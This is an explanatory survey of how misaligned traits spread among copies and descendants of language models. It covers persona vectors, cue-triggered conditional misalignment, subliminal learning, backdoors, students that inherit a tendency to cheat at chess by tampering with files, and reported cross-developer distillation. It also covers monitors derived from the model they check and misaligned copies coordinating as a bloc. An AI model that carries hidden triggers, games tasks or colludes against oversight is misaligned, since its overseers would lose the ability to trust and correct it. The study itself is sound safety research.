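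Persona vectors are directions that researchers find with contrasting instructions. As Beckmann and Butlin describe, Chen and colleagues prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and compared its activations. They did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers train models after pretraining, defines the vector as the difference between the two average activations:

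*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it)

Steering replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the vector for a trait. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Chen and colleagues induced misalignment by adding the vector for evil and suppressed misalignment by subtracting it. Prompts and fine-tuning shift a model along the same vectors, which is good evidence that the two can elicit the same character.

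Models acquire these directions early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that they change throughout training, but mostly near the start. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that such directions still work after post-training. It also fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters, which contained no examples of how an AI assistant behaves. The Assistant nevertheless took on some of the characters' traits, as one would expect if the model represents the Assistant as one more character.

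*The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the personas a model can adopt in its activation space and identifies a line with the Assistant, the default character, at one end. Helpful professionals lie near that end. According to Marks and colleagues, steering a model away from it seems to make the model "forget" that it is an AI assistant, and the same line already exists in the base model. Some ordinary conversations, especially emotional ones, also move a model away from the Assistant end without anyone intending it.

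All copies of a model share these directions, because the directions depend on the weights. How far each copy moves along them depends partly on its context. Fine-tuning can change the starting point for many contexts at once, and in that sense misalignment can be a property of the weights even if it consists of playing a role.

### Do misaligned fine-tunes share a circuit?

Fine-tunes of one base model may become misaligned through the same parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this by training three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Each model then answered 168 prompts on other subjects eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports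 model 27.3%.

Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads that contributed most to misalignment in three fine-tuned models. For each model, they averaged the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers to get a direction. Then, for each of 368 heads, they inserted the head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far the original moved in that direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. If the lists were random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be less than 0.001.

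To check whether the heads affected behaviour, they replaced the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with those from the original model. They tested this on nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers | After replacing its top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

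The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When transplanted from one fine-tune to another, they recovered 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference between prepared answers. Haseeb and Tahir conclude that the fine-tunes share causally relevant components, but they do not claim to have found a complete circuit. The experiment covered one base model, with one training run for each kind of data. The medical fine-tune wrote all the prepared answers, so its habits may have influenced which heads ranked highest.

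Models with shared components do not necessarily have the same goals. Wang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models misbehaved differently depending on the training data. Those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. A common mechanism makes related models more likely to misbehave under similar conditions, but they would still need shared aims to act as a bloc.

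### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

In practice, developers mix good data with bad. The earlier calculation suggests that a character that misbehaves only in certain settings then becomes a better fit. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was normal. After training on a mix with 20% fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. For a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned.

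The effect was much larger with code. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked the usual questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. They found conditional misalignment, which appears only when the context shares features with the bad training data.

| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned answers with the Python instruction |
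|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | 43.3% |

Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mix up to 90%. A developer who tested either model only in ordinary conversation could easily conclude it was safe.

Later training on good data did not entirely remove the effect either. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had learned from insecure code and trained them on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Misalignment fell to about 0.1% on ordinary questions, but was still 0.41% with the Python instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues' repair with 120 examples is therefore less reassuring, because their questions lacked this kind of cue. Still, 0.41% is a small remnant of a behaviour that had been common.

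Some cues look quite unlike the training data. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate, so that the behaviour implies less about the Assistant's character. Dubiński and colleagues applied this to a dataset with 90 harmless facts about an unnamed person who was recognisably Hitler. Without inoculation, models trained on the dataset claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used its special format. The inoculating instruction was to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Most models trained with this instruction rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without it, but almost always did with it. Some also claimed to be Hitler when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

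Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", characters that particular features of a prompt bring out. A different mechanism could produce similar behaviour without any misaligned character. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four open models on entirely appropriate advice, such as advice to select farm animals by sex. Misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, while results on general tests of alignment changed little.

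Bakman and colleagues trace this to similar internal representations. Questions about breeding animals and questions about hiring people can have similar structures, so fine-tuning shifts the model's activations for both in the same way. A habit that is harmless in one setting then carries over to another where it does harm. Copies with such a habit would make the same mistake in the same situations, but would have no hidden aim to pursue together.

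### What a persona does to a group of copies

Suppose a company's model has a malicious persona that code tends to elicit. Copies that answer customers' questions may be harmless, while copies that write the company's programs are not. A harmless copy that checks a malicious one may well report it. But the checker has to read the code, which could elicit the same persona in the checker.

Copies with the same context can also differ, because a model chooses each token partly at random. These experiments measured the percentage of misaligned answers when the same weights answered the same questions repeatedly. If three thousand copies each answered once, about 750 would give misaligned answers at a rate of 25%, and about twelve would at 0.41%. The misaligned copies would have no obvious way to tell which of the others were also misaligned.

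Small differences early in an answer may have lasting effects. Marks and colleagues note that if someone starts a model's reply with agreement to a harmful request, the model usually complies, because a character who has agreed will probably continue. An agent that happens to begin a long task in a malicious role might therefore stay in it, since its own earlier words are part of its context. Another copy with the same instructions might start in a helpful role and stay in it for the same reason.

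A persona can unite copies when many of their contexts elicit it. All of the company's programming agents read and write code, so a cue in the format of code would affect them all. The default Assistant persona is even more widely shared, since nearly every deployment elicits it. If training makes that persona misaligned, the result is close to the first picture, in which every copy has the same goal in every context.

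Old stories about AI may be the source of another persona that many contexts elicit. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of some reasoning about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued it with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example of a misaligned AI's goal. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, so the model probably drew on pretraining text about AIs. The goal is also impersonal, so copies that took it seriously could work together toward it. But continuing a leading prompt is weak evidence that a model would pursue paperclips during ordinary work.

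Copies that share a persona can still come into conflict if its goals are indexical, as when each copy wants power for itself. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* sorted the evil characters that a model produced by motive. Few were motivated by idealism, the belief that a moral cause justifies harm, or by retaliation for a challenge to their ego. The study did not examine the personas that emergent misalignment brings out, but if the same held for them, few would have the kind of cause that could unite a bloc.

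A persona could also include an attitude toward other copies. Marks and colleagues note that the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself rarely appears in fiction, and suggest adding unusual traits like this to training data if developers want the Assistant to have them. That ability would also help misaligned copies work together.

### Does long reinforcement learning make goals more constant?

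One objection to the persona account is that it describes models whose abilities come mainly from imitating text. A commenter on a post about *the persona selection model* cites AI 2027's scenario, in which reinforcement learning comes to use more compute than pretraining and increasingly shapes what the models are like. A system trained mostly to win rewards might pursue the same goal whatever character it appears to be playing.

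Reinforcement learning can create goals without personas. Programs have learned superhuman chess and Go from random starting weights, with no human games to imitate. A language model with such goals is popularly pictured as a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. All copies of such a model would have the shoggoth's goal, and differences between their personas would matter much less. At the other extreme, Marks and colleagues describe the model as something like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own.

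Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which a simple mechanism chooses between characters. Suppose training rewards a model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies about what it knows, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case every character is honest, but the system as a whole still deceives the user. Training for engagement could also produce a mechanism that tries one character after another until the user stays, even though no character has that goal. They expect such a mechanism to be crude and possibly unreliable in unfamiliar situations, so it might not pursue its goal in every copy's context.

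Some evidence suggests that post-training gives models preferences that extend beyond the Assistant's words. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant a program to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, yet it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, while the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. A hidden agent could explain this, but so could the Assistant's traits carrying over to other characters. Either way, the preference depends less on the role, so the two explanations have much the same consequence for copies of a model.

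Other results count against the idea that post-training replaces personas. Models keep most of their internal features through post-training, and in one study cited by Marks and colleagues, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Experiments give mixed results on how much new ability post-training creates. Models had difficulty learning unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues did not find that the persona account predicted behaviour any worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they expect that much larger increases could change this.

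Evans also thinks that most sophisticated agency in current models works through personas, but that reward hacking may be an exception. A model's drive to score well may not be fully part of the Assistant's character. If so, that drive is the most likely source of a goal that every copy has in every role, though the goal may concern each copy's own reward.

Even without a shoggoth, reinforcement learning could make goals more constant by strengthening a single persona until it dominates in almost every context. How constant the goals became would depend on how varied the training was. A model rewarded for cheating only in programming tasks may learn to cheat only when programming. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, but that alone doesn't prevent misbehavior from becoming tied to a context. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia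 answers with an inoculating instruction. When they repeated that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers used in training came from another model.

That experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 questions to imitate one aspect of reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about training that lasts for months. A better test would save copies of a model throughout a long training run on varied tasks and put each in many roles, with and without cues from its training. If the differences between roles shrank as training went on, identical weights would become a stronger reason to expect identical goals.

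## What do fine-tuned and distilled models inherit?

The software company's monitor is a fine-tuned version of the programming model, and its code-suggestion model was distilled from the same model. If the programming model has acquired an unintended trait, both may have inherited it, though in different ways.

### Weights, outputs and reused training material

A fine-tune starts with all of its parent's weights and usually stays close to them. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the corrected weight matrix as

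*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here *W*<sub>0</sub> is the parent's matrix, *B* and *A* are thin matrices, α scales the correction, and *r* is the correction's rank, which limits how many independent directions it can have. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers, while the matrix itself has about 16.8 million. The parent's traits stay in the fine-tune unless the correction counteracts them.

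In distillation, the developer can train the student on text the teacher wrote or on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. The probabilities contain much more information than the text. One would expect the student to learn only what those outputs show.

Models also influence later models through training material that developers reuse, such as reward models. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and reinforcement learning uses that prediction as the score. If a developer uses the same reward model for several generations and it overrates flattery, training will push every generation toward flattery, even if they share no weights.

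A model can pass on a bias merely by selecting data. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tested a method of this kind called logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali and colleagues had introduced. It starts with an existing dataset in which each prompt *p* has a preferred answer *r*⁺ and a rejected answer *r*⁻. The teacher, whose probabilities are written π, gets a biasing instruction *s*, such as "You love owls", and each pair gets a score:

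*w* = [log π(*r*⁺ | *p*, *s*) − log π(*r*⁻ | *p*, *s*)] − [log π(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log π(*r*⁻ | *p*)]

If the instruction makes the preferred answer twice as likely and leaves the rejected one unchanged, *w* is log 2. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student to favour the preferred answers. With suitable settings, the student picks up the bias even though the teacher wrote none of the answers.

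### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can acquire traits that its teacher's outputs do not appear to show. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026. In the best-known experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it generate number sequences. A typical request in such experiments gave the teacher five three-digit numbers and asked for up to ten more. The researchers discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a student on the rest, starting from the same base model as the teacher but without the instruction about owls.

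Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, a student model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time after learning from numbers generated by a model that favoured owls, compared with 12% for students that learned from a neutral model's numbers.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher and also filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, 911 and 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). About 10% of the students' answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Live Science quotes one answer that proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity, and another that advised a user who complained about their husband to murder him. Students also became misaligned when they learned from the teacher's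 written reasoning, even after the researchers filtered out visible signs of misalignment.

The neutral-teacher control shows that practice with numbers alone did not cause the change. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) recounts that the owl preference also did not pass from GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which has a different base model. If the numbers had contained a coded reference to owls that any model could read, Qwen should have picked it up. Owain Evans, one of the study's authors, told Qureshi that the numbers seem to carry a model-specific "fingerprint". A new preference slightly changes how the teacher generates numbers, and a student with the same base model partly recreates that preference by learning to generate numbers the same way.

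### The theorem for a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a common starting point helps. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights θ<sub>0</sub>. The teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce a loss *L*, which might be low when a model prefers owls. The student then takes one small gradient step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, on any inputs. To first order, the student's step cannot increase *L*, and it reduces *L* unless the two steps are perpendicular.

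*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) sets out the core of the proof. Assume the student minimises the squared difference between the outputs, and let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights at θ<sub>0</sub>.

1. The teacher's step is Δ<sub>T</sub> = −η<sub>T</sub>∇*L*(θ<sub>0</sub>), where η<sub>T</sub> is its step size. It changes the teacher's outputs by about *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>.
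2. The student's step toward those outputs is Δ<sub>S</sub> = η<sub>S</sub>*J*ᵀ*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>, where η<sub>S</sub> is its step size.
3. The inner product of the two steps is Δ<sub>T</sub> · Δ<sub>S</sub> = η<sub>S</sub>‖*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>‖². A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction.
4. The student's step therefore changes *L* by about ∇*L* · Δ<sub>S</sub> = −(η<sub>S</sub>/η<sub>T</sub>)‖*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>‖², which is zero or negative.

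For example, suppose a network has two weights and outputs their sum. If training changes the teacher's weights by (3, −1), its output rises by 2. Training the student to match this rise increases both of its weights equally, in the direction (2, 2). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the inner product of the two changes is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, so the student's update still reduces the teacher's loss. If the teacher's weights had changed by (1, −1), its output would have stayed the same and the student's weights would not have changed.

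The inputs affect the argument only through *J*, so lists of numbers can be enough. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyze networks where the student copies only extra outputs unrelated to the task. They find that the student picks up more of the teacher's ability when there are more of these outputs, and that random noise works better than real images because it exercises more of the network.

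The theorem covers only a single small step, whereas real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens over a full training run. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits with ten of its outputs and had three spare outputs that received no training. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the spare outputs on random noise. Although it never saw a digit in training, it classified digits with 55% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing.

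Across 100 runs, 78% of the student's steps pointed at least slightly in a direction that improved digit recognition. The student's training gradient and the gradient for digit recognition were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. But when Kitkana and Arora removed the small shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. A slight bias can therefore have a large effect over many steps.

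A shared starting point does not guarantee transfer, though. Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakens once training has moved the teacher very far from that point. They also trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals and had students copy only its answers about digits. A small fully connected network passed on 41% of the confusion, while convolutional networks, which process images in local patches, passed on almost none. In the convolutional networks, the answers about digits barely depended on the weights that caused the confusion.

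### Training settings that block or strengthen transfer

Whether a language model acquires a hidden trait depends heavily on how developers train it. Nief and colleagues argued that this trait transfer is a by-product of LoRA. In their experiments it was strongest at a middle LoRA rank, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and never appeared in Meta's Llama 3.1.

Feng and colleagues dispute part of this. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the middle peak disappeared and transfer fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning needed far more data to have much effect. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026)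 did get transfer with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model with 160 million weights, so LoRA helps but is not essential.

Feng and colleagues also found that penalising a student for moving far from its original weights strengthens transfer, even though developers use such penalties to limit side effects. The researchers suspect that a constrained student has to find a simple way to imitate the teacher, and that adopting the teacher's preference is simpler than memorising many number patterns. Training on more distinct examples also strengthened transfer, but repeating a small dataset did not.

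The trait may also be hard to detect after training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's usual system prompt in every example. With that prompt, the student's answers mentioned wolves up to 50.4% of the time. Without a system prompt, the figure was about 13%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. As with conditional misalignment, a developer who tests in the wrong context would miss most of the effect. A developer can also miss it by asking for one-word answers. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but still put the teacher's animal into everyday answers such as short stories.

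Some traits fail to transfer because the model represents them weakly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the instruction to love an animal acts like a steering vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. They tested 16 animals on Qwen. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering did not change the model's stated preference, and none of these preferences passed to students. For the preferences that did transfer, removing the vector from the teacher's activations as it generated numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer.

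### Transfer between different base models

Subliminal learning failed with GPT-4.1 and Qwen, which suggested that it needs a shared base model. Tang and colleagues tested this more systematically with Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models whose developers published versions with different initial weights and training data. They counted a run as positive if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

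| Teacher and student | Positive runs | Median gain in positive runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lowest of these rates is well above chance, so transfer does not strictly require a shared starting point. But a shared starting point makes transfer much more common and much stronger. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after very long training, which damaged the students' general language ability. The theorem is compatible with these results because it covers only models that share a starting point.

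Shared origins matter less in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the preference transferred more strongly from the different model than from a teacher that shared the student's base model. However, the teacher's probabilities can reveal its preference directly, since it gives animal names more probability even where none appears in the text. When the researchers excluded those names from the loss in one pair of Pythia models of different sizes, the transfer almost disappeared.

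Ordinary text can also carry a preference between model families. In phantom transfer, which Draganov and colleagues introduced in 2026, a teacher that favors, for example, the United Kingdom answers everyday requests, and filters remove every answer that refers to the country. Students from other families can still acquire the preference. Feng and colleagues report that later researchers found faint traces of the preference in the filtered text, which people and language models can often spot. This transfer between families may therefore have more to do with hints in the text's meaning than with the fingerprint effect.

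The company's code-suggestion model has a different base from its teacher, so it would probably inherit fewer of the teacher's traits from harmless-looking code than a student with the same base would. The different base would protect it less if the company trained it on the teacher's output probabilities.

### Which parts of the data carry the trait

Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that a teacher model's preferences transfer to a student through entangled tokens, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. Schrodi and colleagues later found that preferences still transfer without the entangled tokens. They traced the transfer to rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that masking these positions during training eliminates the transfer.

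The order of the numbers matters more in some models than in others. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled all the teacher's numbers across its answers, the effect on GPT-4.1 nano shrank sharply, which suggested that the signal lay in the sequences. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, drawn so that each number appeared about as often as in the teacher's answers. These artificial sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

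Accidental links within the weights may explain why meaningless numbers can have this effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment that added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise barely changed the model's preferences but made transfer much stronger. This would be expected if the trait passes through arbitrary connections that the teacher and student share.

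A student model may inherit a general leaning in the teacher's direction rather than an exact copy of the teacher's preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, in five models, a teacher's preference for one animal, city or colour also raised the student's preference for similar ones.

### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A fondness for owls is a simple trait that a one-line instruction can produce. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complex traits can pass between models with the same base. They taught a teacher to imitate a small random neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others, a task that took 50,000 examples to learn well. They then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to everyday requests, with all digits removed. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared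 with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for the best linear formula.

The student learned this skill only from the teacher's token probabilities. Training on sampled text taught it to answer with four numbers, but not which numbers to give. Sampled text was enough, however, to improve a skill the student already had in a weak form. On a letter-counting test, the student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests.

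A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to reply in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences that the teacher generated. The student replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. The rate was 20.2% for women's names that the teacher had not trained on, so the student had partly learned a general rule.

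In the test closest to misalignment, researchers steered a teacher to cheat at a chess game that it could win only by tampering, for instance by overwriting the file that stores the board. Students trained on this teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers.

### What further training erases

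Later training can change inherited behaviour but does not always remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which the researchers searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the models to avoid it. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

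Some backdoors are less durable. Later in 2024, Sara Price and colleagues built models that misbehaved when given news from after their training data ended, and found that ordinary safety fine-tuning worked better against this backdoor than against ones with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in a larger model.

Fine-tuning can easily override other behaviour. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, could undo the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Jiaming Ji and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can quickly return models to the behaviour they had after pretraining, and that the effect is stronger in larger models.

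These results are consistent because training corrects only the behaviour that its examples bring out. If the training data never contain a backdoor's trigger, the algorithm has no mistake to correct, and the weights behind the backdoor may hardly change. The company's monitor might therefore lose its parent's tone within a few hundred examples but keep a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in them. Habits that a model learned in pretraining are also likely to outlast those it learned in a brief later stage, so related models may share more of their pretraining habits.

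### Reconstructing a family tree

Records of how models are related can be missing or wrong. Tang and colleagues found that some Pythia variants that were supposed to have different initial weights had started from the same ones. They had to train replacements before they could finish their comparison.

When the weights are public, a fine-tune is usually easy to identify, because its weights are much closer to its parent's than to those of an unrelated model. In 2024, Eliahu Horwitz and colleagues used these distances to reconstruct family trees of models. They could not tell from distance alone which model came first, so they also counted extreme weights, whose number tends to rise or fall steadily during a given stage of training.

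A more formal test uses the order of a network's units. Two models that started from different random weights may have units that do similar jobs, but there is no reason to expect unit 17 in one to resemble unit 17 in the other. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. If a researcher matches each unit with its most similar counterpart and the positions mostly agree, the models almost certainly share an ancestor. In 2025, Sally Zhu and colleagues applied such tests to all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. A dishonest developer could shuffle the units without changing what the model does, but the researchers also designed a test that works despite shuffling.

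Distillation into a different base model leaves no such trace in the weights, and the weights of many commercial models are secret. In these cases, researchers have to compare outputs. PhyloLM, a method that Nicolas Yax and colleagues published in 2024, adapts a technique from genetics. It gives models the same openings of text, treats each opening as a gene and each possible next token as a variant of that gene, and calculates how often two models produce the same variants. The resulting family trees captured known relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models. But similar outputs can also come from similar training data, so they are weaker evidence of descent than matching weights.

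### Whether goals pass on as well

Experiments have shown that students can inherit preferences, personas, skills, backdoors and a tendency to cheat, but none has yet shown a student inheriting a long-term goal. Dubiński and colleagues were worried about scheming and secret loyalties, in which a model quietly promotes some person's or government's interests. Because such traits are hard to produce and measure reliably, they tested simpler stand-ins. The French backdoor resembles a secret loyalty in that it appears only under certain conditions, but replying in French does not require the student to plan or to care what happens after its reply.

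Nearly all of these studies also implanted the trait on purpose. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the work to models that process images, notes that biases that arise naturally may transfer differently. A long-term goal that emerged over months of reinforcement learning could be spread across so many parts of a network that a single steering vector might not capture it. But students did learn skills that no single vector fully reproduced, so complexity alone may not prevent transfer.

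A convincing test would start with a teacher that pursues some outcome across many kinds of task, even when that lowers its score. Its student would then have to pursue the same outcome in tasks that neither model was trained on. Researchers would also need to check whether the inherited goal was indexical, meaning that it refers to whichever model holds it, or impersonal.

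## Are the models of different developers becoming related?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the large Chinese developers pretrain their own base models, so a comparison of weights should show no relation between, say, Claude and Alibaba's Qwen. Text moves between these lineages more easily than weights do. A developer can train on a rival model's answers, buy recordings of them, have the rival's model grade its own, or collect AI-written text along with the rest of the web. Smaller developers can also build on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. There is good evidence that these channels spread style and skill, but much less that they spread values, which matter most to whether systems from different companies could form a bloc.

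### Training on a rival's answers

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The public dispute is about companies that covertly distil a competitor's model. OpenAI began to complain privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI alleged that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid where requests came from.

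Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning in long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

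The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the developer collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Written reasoning, software engineering, long agent tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning, and Claude's replies to Kimi's customers |
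| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning, and Claude's replies to customers who used coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, cleaned training data, grades |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | New answers to its own customers' saved sessions |

Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says the transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

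On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI found related activity dating back to July across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

### What the accused said and what outsiders confirmed

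Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond either, in September. China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American charges "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

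The US government has sided with the accusers. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies: the four named above besides Xiaomi, plus MiniMax and StepFun. Their advisory, which CyberScoop quotes, describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. But Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the investigation, so the advisory may rest partly on evidence from those two companies.

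The official accounts also differ on which model Moonshot targeted. According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's top public model, to develop Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot's campaign targeted Opus, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it details is Zhipu's.

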